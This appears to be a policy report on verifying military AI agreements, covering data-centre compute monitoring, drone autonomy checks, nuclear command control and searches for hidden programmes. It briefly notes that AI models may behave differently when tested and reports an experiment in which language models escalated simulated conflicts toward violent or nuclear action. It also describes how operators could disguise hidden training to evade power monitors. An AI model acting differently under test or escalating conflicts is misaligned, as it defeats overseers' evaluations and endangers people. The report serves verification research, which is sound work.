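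| Whistleblower programmes | Employees meet inspectors regularly and can report violations in confidence | How many people know about the violation, and how loyal they are | Available soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Whether accomplices can lie convincingly | Available soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Each state's own capabilities, but not the host's co-operation | Already in use; effectiveness unclear, and others cannot easily check the findings |

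The first layer would reveal the most about a chip's work but has the worst security problems. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in security features of this kind, both its own and a competitor's. Makers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used the technology in a pilot project with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, running safety tests on a model without exposing either side's secrets. But those participants were co-operating, and rival states might not.

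Taps and sensors remove the need to trust the operator's chips. Keeping the margin of error small might require a device for each chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

The layers that rely on people work because large AI projects employ many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce these numbers, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

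The study's scope and assumptions limit its use. It covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and it does not address enforcement. It assumes that operators must file declarations and that negotiators can express their rules in terms of models, data and code. However, it also assumes a formidable opponent, a government that can enlist its own chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies in the deception.

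Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually have six largely independent assurances of compliance. They expect the technical layers to be vulnerable to circumvention until the open research problems are solved. They are optimistic because they have sketched a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but this is much weaker evidence than a working system.

Layers of verification are independent only if they miss violations for unrelated reasons. Three independent layers that each miss one violation in five will all miss the same violation less than 1 per cent of the time, but the figure stays at 20 per cent if the same cause defeats all three. For example, a small, carefully vetted team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and would give foreign spies fewer people to recruit.

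### Physical access in place of new technology

Scher and Thiergart organise their report around three tasks: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and checking that the model a state submits for testing is the one it uses. They judge that most of the methods they review need years of research, but find that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace the missing technology. Inspectors who can count chips in person do not need chips that report their own location. Temporary access to an operator's code would let inspectors record how its permitted jobs behave, which would make later monitoring from outside more reliable.

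One of Scher and Thiergart's preferred methods requires access to the equipment but not to the code. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a link to the outside that is too slow for joint training. They think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment.

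The limit would have to depend on the size of the group. A group of 128 H100s working alone at 40 per cent of top speed could still perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months.

Both studies support repeating samples of declared work on trusted computers and using whistleblowers and interviews. They differ on whether it is enough to recognise the type of work a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart expect recognition to be difficult against a hostile state but possibly feasible, especially after temporary access to the code. Baker and colleagues treat it as a supplement, because knowing that a chip is training a model does not show whether the training is allowed.

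A third report, by Harack and colleagues at Oxford in 2025, also relies on physical control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) credits it with the idea of "digital perimeters", which commit an operator to a fixed record of the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. Baker and colleagues cite it for the suggestion that human auditors who see confidential results could volunteer to be physically isolated so that they cannot pass the results on. Both ideas use control over a boundary to make up for the lack of chips that everyone trusts.

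Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for such a perimeter. It would sit on every data link between a cluster and the outside, hash all the traffic, and remove places where an operator could hide a message, such as the timing of data packets. Optical splitters would let the operator confirm that inspectors receive only hashes. Inspectors could later challenge a random selection of records. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one false record, by the formula used above for chips.

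The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, but their paper presents only a design. The device is meant to make it hard to get the results of a hidden training run out of the cluster, but it would not stop the run itself.

### Monitoring devices tested in 2026

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether outsiders can tell what a chip is doing from the electricity it uses. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even when the models were new to it. Training is identifiable mainly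 because the chip periodically stops to adjust the model's weights, which it does not do when running a finished model.

The researchers then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested detection software on each disguise after it had learned from the others. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule aimed at the brief dip in power during the weight adjustment raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 per cent, though an inspector would not usually know which disguise to write a rule for.

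In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that chips already report, such as power and temperature, to detect ML training. Their method reached 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip, though detection fell to about 43 per cent against the hardest disguise. It needs no extra hardware, but the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them.

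Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach on one H200 GPU. The monitor was trained only on declared work and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 hidden training episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity. But the chip was idle for almost all of that time, and less than half an hour was real declared AI work, which is too little to rule out several false alarms an hour.

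The monitor also depends heavily on the recordings it learns from. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously whenever the chip was idle, so inspectors would at least know that something was wrong. But the monitor missed hidden training, and gave no sign of a fault, when he mixed a small amount of training into the recordings. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the recordings, repeat them over several days, and later test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves.

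These monitors are meant to identify the kind of work a chip is doing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. A single operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying, so an energy reading does not give an exact count of operations. Inspectors have to allow for declared work that uses the most energy per operation, which means an operator whose declared work uses less can put the difference toward hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

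Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, cannot exceed the smaller of

(2.19 − 1.10)*h* ÷ 0.51 + 0.26  and  2(1 − *h*)

In the first expression, 0.51 picojoules is the least energy a hidden operation can use, and 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws apart from its calculations. The second expression includes a 2 because the chip can work twice as fast with less precise numbers. The two expressions both equal about 1.16 when *h* is about 0.42. In the worst case, then, the chip could do more hidden work than its full capacity at the declared precision without the meter revealing it.

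That is a theoretical ceiling, but in trials Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising its total energy use above what honest work could explain. The ceiling would fall to 0.34 if inspectors could repeat the declared work and also knew the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet provide. It would fall to 0.059 if they could also assume that the hidden work resembled one of two calculations the team had measured and that the chip was never cold.

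Even the best of these figures is too imprecise for a large site. If 0.059 applied to the 100,000 H100s in the example, the hidden work could reach 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations a month, 15 times the limit. Nobody has shown that it does, since the figure comes from single A100s and Kimpson and colleagues offer no estimate for a whole facility. Power meters are more promising as one check among several than as a way to account for all of a site's computation.

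### What changes at a military site

At sensitive military sites, the MIRI draft would rely more on automated checks and less on physical access, which Scher and Thiergart say compensates for immature technology. Verification at military data centres would therefore depend the most on technology that does not yet work, with the least physical access to compensate for it.

Classified work undermines the checks on records. The trusted cluster needs the code and data to repeat a calculation, but an armed force may refuse to let either enter a computer that a rival supplied. Kimpson's monitor does not need the code, but inspectors must know about every type of job and witness a recording of each. A list of job types alone could reveal when a headquarters was planning an operation. Limits on the connections between groups of chips look more suitable, because the armed force could run any secret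 program that did not need thousands of chips at once.

Many classified networks are air-gapped, which means they have no connection to outside networks. An air gap makes it harder for the chips to join a training run spread over several sites. It also prevents the delay-based location check, because the chips can't respond to a distant server. A perimeter device would have no traffic to record, but someone could still carry a finished model out on a portable drive. And if officers use the model inside the base, its results never need to leave. Power sensors would still work, but they would have to store their readings until inspectors collected them in person.

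Computing is harder to account for when a facility does both civilian and military work. Suppose the operator reserves 20,000 of its 100,000 chips for classified work and exempts them from checks. At 40 per cent of top speed, those chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations a month, 20 times the limit, so careful accounting for the other 80,000 would achieve little. Separate halls with their own power supplies and network links would at least stop the operator from secretly moving work between the two groups of chips. Inspectors would still need some check on the classified hall, even if only a count of the chips and a limit on their connections.

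Alarms are also harder to interpret at a mixed site. Kimpson's monitor signalled an alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. An unplanned weather forecast for a naval exercise could trigger it just as a forbidden training run would, and the operator might be unable to explain the alarm without revealing the exercise.

The methods that rely on people are probably weaker too. Military staff have passed security vetting, and those who reported a secret project to foreign inspectors could face prosecution. The inspectors could not search freely for willing witnesses, since in nuclear arms control, as Baker and colleagues note, the host's representatives accompany them at all times.

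Baker and colleagues say their methods might verify a restriction on large models specialised for military purposes, which inspectors could check by looking for weapons data in the training material. They add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

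## Checking weapons and command systems

Inspectors may account for every large data centre and still not know which weapons need a person's approval to fire, so they also have to examine the weapons. The main difficulty is that a remotely operated drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warn that converting one into the other could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, calls it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack on its own, partly because its owner could change the software after an inspection.

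The checks below are proposals, and no inspectorate is known to have used them on autonomous weapons.

### Bodies, radios and processors

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be fairly easy to verify. Inspectors could look for vehicles that have no room for a crew but have bomb bays, mounting points or guns. A software update cannot change these features. But Altmann counts around 40 countries that own armed uncrewed aircraft, and he does not expect these countries to give up the aircraft soon. If an agreement allowed remotely operated drones, counting them would still limit how many a state could convert to autonomous use. Altmann proposes that states exchange photographs and dimensions of each type, admit observers to manoeuvres and open their bases to inspection.

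Inspecting a drone's internal parts can provide a little more evidence of whether it operated autonomously. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests examining drones that have been shot down, which are plentiful in a war like Ukraine's. If a drone has no means of receiving commands, he considers that strong evidence that it operated autonomously. However, it might instead have flown to coordinates a person chose before take-off, a practice few people object to. A working receiver is weaker evidence of human control, because it does not show that anyone was using it.

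Kallenborn also treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious, because ordinary processors can also run AI and may be fast enough for a small drone. A simple calculation supports his caution. A vehicle-recognition model that needs 5 billion operations per image and processes ten images a second would need 50 billion operations a second, which is one twenty-thousandth of an H100's top speed and within reach of many cheap general-purpose processors.

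The absence of an AI chip is stronger evidence of compliance on a large aircraft that has to track many objects at once than on a simpler one. Finding a chip proves little on any drone, since the chip may only help it navigate. Mittelsteadt recommends inspecting hardware first to identify the systems that need further inspection.

### Inspecting part of the code

Mittelsteadt assumes that no armed force will open all of a drone's software to foreigners, so he divides the drone into subsystems. The owner may keep some closed, such as the operating system and fuel management, and inspectors must assume that these "quarantine zones" contain AI. The owner opens only the subsystems that matter to the agreement, which Mittelsteadt calls "verification zones". If the agreement requires a person to authorise the use of force, the subsystem that releases the weapon has to be open.

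Inspectors then read that subsystem's code and trace where its instructions can come from. The drone passes if firing instructions can come only from open parts that contain no AI, and it fails if a closed part can issue them.

The owner can separate the zones physically, by running no wire between them, or with a "checkpoint", a short program that every instruction must pass through. A checkpoint might accept target coordinates from a closed navigation system but reject an order to fire from the same source. Inspectors would need to understand only the checkpoint and the open code.

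The method would require new designs, because the subsystems of existing drones are closely interconnected. Mittelsteadt expects armed forces to make the changes gradually, as they buy new equipment. He also warns that revealing the code could help a rival hack the drone. The code can show that the drone obeys only its control station, but not that a person at the station sent the order, so inspectors would have to examine the station too.

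To detect later changes, inspectors could store a hash of the open code and compare it with a new hash at the next visit. But the owner could load a forbidden version between visits and restore the original before inspectors return. Mittelsteadt suggests a device that hashes the code at intervals and transmits the result. An armed force would probably object to a drone that sends extra signals over a battlefield. Legitimate updates would also change the hash, though less often if the hash covered only the weapon-release code.

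Mittelsteadt also proposes using the faint electromagnetic radiation (Van Eck radiation) that circuits emit as they run. A sensor would learn the patterns of the inspected software and report unfamiliar ones. He cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which this method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But the sensor does not exist yet. Worn circuits emit differently, and power lines and jamming equipment interfere with the readings, so a drone in combat could set off frequent false alarms.

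He also considers obfuscation, which scrambles code so that inspectors can keep a working copy without understanding it. DARPA estimated at the time that an expert could undo the best scrambling in about a day.

### Trials and tests of behaviour

Inspectors could instead watch the drone in a trial. For example, they could jam its radio link as it approached a target and see whether it held its fire. A single unapproved attack would prove that the drone could act alone. If it held its fire in 300 trials, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would attack without approval less than 1 per cent of the time in similar conditions.

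The result of a trial would apply only to the software loaded that day and to similar conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks of AI targeting, so a drone that behaved well on a desert range might not do so in a city. AI models may also behave differently when being tested.

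Fujimoto and Benz argue that such tests lack the kind of physical measurement that made older treaties verifiable. Experts from either side could repeat a measurement like the neutron count under the INF Treaty and judge the result against an objective standard.

In a 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Tests are least likely to catch rare behaviour of this kind. If a model did something forbidden on average once in 1,000 runs, 300 test runs would miss it 74 per cent of the time.

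Fujimoto and Benz suggest investigating whether the compute behind a military system predicts how dangerous it is. If it did, inspectors would have something physical to measure. The hypothesis looks unpromising for small drones, which need little compute.

### Recording each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks after they happen. Their draft rule requires a person to select every target and start every attack, under an accountable commander. A state could keep evidence that a person had ordered each strike, even though it could not prove that its drones lacked an autonomous mode. Changing the software after an inspection would then matter less, because the evidence concerns what the drone did.

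They would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, where people react too slowly, provided that these defences are supervised by a person and never target people.

The evidence would come from two kinds of recorder. The "black boxes", one at the operator's console and one on the drone, would store the full record of an attack, which would stay with the state that carried it out. The "glass boxes", named for their public design, would store only hashes of those records and the times of events. An international inspectorate would collect the hashes during visits or over a secure link, and anyone who stole its database would learn nothing useful about the fighting.

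Inspectors could later ask for the records of attacks chosen at random, or of any that looked suspicious. If 2 per cent of a state's attacks were autonomous, a random sample of 150 would include at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Altmann lists two grounds for suspicion: reactions that seem too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control. Kallenborn cautions that drones following pre-programmed routes can look like a coordinated swarm. He thinks drones that adapt to events are better evidence of coordination.

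A state could still keep an autonomous mode in reserve for a major war. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann reply that routine inspections and national intelligence should reveal any preparations large enough to be a strategic threat. That is more plausible for large aircraft, which need long test programmes, than for small drones.

### A disputed drone strike

Suppose a drone belonging to state A destroys a lorry near a border village, killing six people. State B claims the drone chose the target itself. According to A's record, the drone's software drew a box around the lorry on the operator's screen at 14:31:58. The operator selected the lorry at 14:32:03 and gave the order to fire at 14:32:05. The missile left the drone at 14:32:06.

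| What the equipment recorded | Who holds it | When the inspectorate receives it |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator saw, a film of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and commander | State A | After the inspectorate asks, probably months later |
| The missile launch and the drone's own data | State A | After the inspectorate asks, probably months later |
| Hashes of both records, with the times of the order and the launch | The glass boxes, then the inspectorate | At the next inspection, or sooner over a secure link |

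When the console's glass box registered the order, it also sent the order's hash and time to the drone's glass box. If they are stored there, the drone was in contact with that console. If they are missing, the drone may have fired on its own, or jamming may have cut the link just after the order.

Altmann proposes that the inspectorate wait until the records no longer matter to the fighting, though not much longer than a year. State A then hands over its files, and the inspectors compare them with the stored hashes. They also check that the order came before the launch. That check requires accurate clocks, because the two events here are only a second apart and an uncorrected quartz clock can drift by more than a second in a day.

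In this case everything matches, which is good evidence that the console sent an order before the drone fired. But a hash cannot show that a file was accurate when the equipment created it. A computer at the console might have sent the order while the recorder stored a staged film of someone's hands. The identity codes come from physical keys, which one officer can lend to another. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave the command is difficult, and Altmann says that researchers still need to systematically study the possibilities for cheating.

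The record is weakest on the operator's judgement. It shows that seven seconds passed between the box appearing and the order, but not whether the operator studied the lorry or simply trusted the software. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and making sure the weapon will hit that target. The film shows what information the operator had, but an investigator could only infer how the operator assessed it.

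This matters because Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. An officer who trusted the box would have broken that rule but left the same files as one who had checked carefully. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that real control is no longer possible by the time an AI system asks a person to approve a strike. The record of the strike on the lorry begins just before the operator selected the target, so it would leave out earlier decisions about where to search and what the software should look for. A longer record would capture more of these decisions, but it would also reveal more about how state A fights.

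The scheme is harder to apply to a drone that destroys itself when it hits its target. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station calculate both hashes. Inspectors would have no separate recorder to recover from the drone. The scheme also covers only registered weapons, so an undeclared drone would leave no record for inspectors to request.

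### Human control of nuclear command

A promise to keep nuclear decisions under human control, such as the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, bars machines from deciding on a launch but does not clearly bar them from interpreting radar data, estimating the number of incoming missiles or drawing up the list of options that worries Kimball.

Armed forces already use AI close to these decisions. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who said in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to analyse large streams of data. Using AI this way is compatible with the promise, but it could leave the person in charge with little independent basis for a decision.

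A false alarm in 1983 shows why the quality of human control matters. Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and reported a false alarm, although procedure called for him to pass on the warning. An officer who followed procedure would also have satisfied a rule that a human must be involved. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether an AI-based system would leave room for disobedience like Petrov's.

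Outsiders can observe almost none of a nuclear command system. They can see radars and command aircraft, but not the software that processes the warnings. The system also has no clear boundary for inspectors to examine. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* counts over 100 separate nuclear command systems in the US Air Force alone, and many non-nuclear networks feed into the wider system.

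Engagement records would not help much either. Inspectors could sample drone strikes because they happen often, but in peacetime there would be no nuclear launches to examine, and evidence after a nuclear war would come too late. States could record exercises, but an exercise does not show which settings a government would use in a real crisis.

Making the promise has mostly required little of states. The United States, Britain and France had each committed to human control by 2022. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) suggested that this made China wary, because Washington seemed to be asking for a concession in return for something it had already promised.

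More detailed commitments might make the promise more meaningful, but not necessarily easier to check. The Arms Control Association recommends technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. They would resemble Mittelsteadt's checkpoints, and a rival would have the same difficulty confirming that they were switched on. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calls for working-level experts from both countries to settle what human control would mean in practice.

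### The proposals published by Brookings

Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang offered more specific rules in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. Sisson works at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and Jiang works at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

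*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes proposals by Sisson and Jiang. Sisson would let only humans in either country initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

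These rules would be hard to verify. A country under cyberattack might be unable to tell whether a person had ordered the attack or an AI system had malfunctioned, because the evidence would be in the attacker's computers. Jiang therefore also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, which would let a government explain itself quickly but not prove its explanation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing crisis line is useful, noting that Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. She expects Beijing would need days or longer to agree on a response.

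Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), Chinese experts had begun to define the phrase more concretely, while American experts did not use it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". An official could argue that a commander exercised this judgment by choosing the area and type of target in advance, even if nobody could intervene later. That argument would be harder to make if a rule required control until the moment of attack.

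The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has so far handled such differences by having each side write its own list of terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* says the aim is for each team to understand exactly what the other means. Separate lists help negotiators avoid misunderstandings, but an inspector examining the strike on the lorry would need a single definition to decide whether seven seconds and a keystroke were enough.

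Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The American wording may also be changing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026) reports that a 5 June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive so that AI respects the chain of command.

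## Searching for undeclared programmes

The checks on data centres and drones start from a list that the inspected state wrote. An undeclared programme is restricted activity missing from that list, whether at a hidden site or inside a declared one. Other governments have to find it from outside evidence, such as chips that never reached their buyer, a small building with a lot of cooling equipment, or an engineer who wants to report it.

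Searches also have to detect a violation within its breakout time, which is the time from starting the violation to gaining a militarily useful capability from it. A search that usually takes five years offers little protection against a violation with a breakout time of one year.

No inspectorate is known to have searched for a hidden military AI site. Evidence on how to find one comes mainly from researchers who map commercial data centres, which their owners mostly do not hide, and from American enforcement of export controls. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 candidate mechanisms, including those for finding covert projects, by informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

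### Tracing chips from factory to owner

A state that wants a lot of compute needs advanced chips, which very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the step that joins them to their memory. Three firms supply that memory. An inspectorate could therefore follow each new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to its installation in a data centre.

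A gap in the record of where chips went can signal an undeclared programme, for example when a shipment does not arrive or a buyer cannot produce the chips it bought. Gaps can also have innocent causes, because chips fail, companies resell them or go bankrupt, and small buyers keep poor records.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, has traced 15.7 million (78 per cent) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Most of the untraced chips have probably not been smuggled, since Epoch worked from public information, which can omit chips in ordinary data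 centres.

Governments could also use private sales records. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to restrain AI and order their companies to sell chips only to licensed customers. The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly from the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC. The other 1.5 per cent of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips. If these were all H100s in one place, running at 40 per cent of top speed, they would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under two and a half hours.

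The AI Futures Project also estimated that China, if it began a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. A reader's comment under the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this estimate. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It is this large because the scenario's agreement starts in 2029, when the world would have far more chips than now. Members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects, and they describe their uncertainty as substantial.

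The United States already looks for diverted chips. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) reported that officials had hidden trackers in some shipments to see whether the chips ended up in China. According to a Reuters story carried by the trade site I-Connect007, the trackers were usually in the packaging and, in one 2024 case, inside the servers. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers* adds that resellers in China now check for them. Trackers help to build a case against a particular smuggler, but they can't show how many chips get through, because officials put them in shipments they already suspect.

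### Satellite and heat imagery

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and much of the equipment that removes the heat is outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as the features that distinguish an AI data centre in satellite images. A large flat-roofed building without them could equally be a warehouse.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what analysts can learn from satellite images of two known sites. One was a data centre that Khazna was building at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The steel did not appear to be nearing completion until August. Analysts could check a government's statements about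 construction in the same way.

The other site was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI has 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's method of counting cooling units gave an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts. The published capacity was 300 megawatts, so the estimate was correct, but its range was as wide as the capacity itself. Photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines there in April 2025, when xAI had permits for 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after residents complained.

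In both cases the analyst knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists warns that finding even very large data centres may not be feasible without knowing their locations, because the buildings can be too generic. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about sites above 10 megawatts. They cite image-recognition software by Joshua Clymer that identified every data centre above that size in its sample but missed the four smaller ones.

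The two assessments are compatible, since recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than searching a country for one. If the software wrongly flagged one building in a thousand in a country with a million large buildings, analysts would have a thousand false alarms to rule out. They would need other information to decide which to examine first.

Epoch AI's work suggests that a search of public sources can miss most of the world's AI chips. The group concentrated on large facilities and located sites that hold about 15 per cent of the total. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it acknowledges that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

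Heat-sensing satellites might help to show whether a building is in use, which ordinary images rarely can. The company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish objects 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists expects warm roofs, chillers and substations to be visible at that resolution, but leaves testing this to future research. Heat alone would not show what a building is used for, since bakeries and steelworks are also warm.

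### Electricity use and the size of the site

Colossus draws about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate 100,000 similar chips need about 150 megawatts and 10,000 need about 15. The table also shows how long each number of H100s, working at 40 per cent of top speed, would take to reach two possible limits on a training run.

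| Chips | Power | Cooling equipment outdoors | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Long rows of cooling towers or chillers | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9½ months | 79 years |

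Koopmanschap and Barten describe the three smaller sites, assuming slightly less power per chip, about 1 kilowatt. A site with 10,000 chips can fit into 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such large cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a supermarket or hotel. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container.

Data centres run day and night, so their demand for electricity is also unusually steady. An electricity company would notice a new customer drawing 150 megawatts, and there are few such customers to investigate. It would notice 15 megawatts too, but many other customers use that much. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some of which use far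 more than 10 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and university campuses can have similar demand. The United States has millions of customers with demand comparable to a 100-kilowatt data centre.

The smaller loads are even harder to interpret at military sites. An air base or naval yard may use 15 megawatts for workshops, radars and housing, so an outsider would learn little from the total. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's co-operation, and its records leave out power that a site generates itself, as Colossus does with turbines.

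The table also shows that an agreement with a stricter cap requires a much better search. To exceed 10²⁶ operations quickly, a state needs something like the largest site, which is hard to hide. To exceed 10²⁴ within a month, it needs only 1,000 chips, and neither satellites nor electricity records are likely to single those out. The search must improve further if negotiators lower the cap over time to keep pace with more efficient training.

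Chips are also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts for the computers alone. It projects that in 2028 the site will have the capacity of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts. Power per H100-equivalent would then fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. A site whose computers use 10 megawatts, near the bottom of the range that satellites can pick out, could hold the equivalent of about 23,000 H100s instead of about 8,400.

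### Purchases, payments and specialists

A hidden data centre needs transformers, chillers and fibre-optic cable as well as chips. Orders for these, payments through newly formed companies and applications to connect to the grid may reveal it before the building is finished. But ordinary data centres and telephone exchanges buy the same equipment, and commercial developers often use obscure companies to hide a project from competitors.

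When published images are not enough to locate a site, Epoch AI's researchers search for documents, such as building permits, that give a more exact address. This works where permits are public, but a project on military land may never need one. In the closest military precedent, American intelligence found North Korea's enrichment programme through the country's purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only two included financial intelligence.

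Only two of the eight proposals include monitoring where researchers work. A government might become suspicious if several chip engineers left well-known companies in the same year and stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped writing about nuclear fission, and told Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but the signal would be weaker in AI, because companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. Experts also leave companies for ordinary reasons, such as changing jobs, retiring or starting new firms. Tracking them could offer little more than a reason to investigate by other means.

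### Whistleblowers

Someone who works on a hidden programme can say where it is and what it is for, which satellite images cannot show. MIRI's draft treaty offers rewards and legal protection to researchers who report secret projects. Baker and colleagues favour confidential reporting to inspectors on a narrow range of subjects, so that employees can report a violation without publishing secrets.

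The Soviet biological weapons programme gives a rough idea of how rarely insiders come forward. Even if Biopreparat's average staff was only 10,000, its employees had worked a combined 140,000 years in the 14 years before one of them, Pasechnik, defected. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 employees would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being exposed each year. If each employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming forward in a given year, the project's annual chance of exposure would be 63 per cent.

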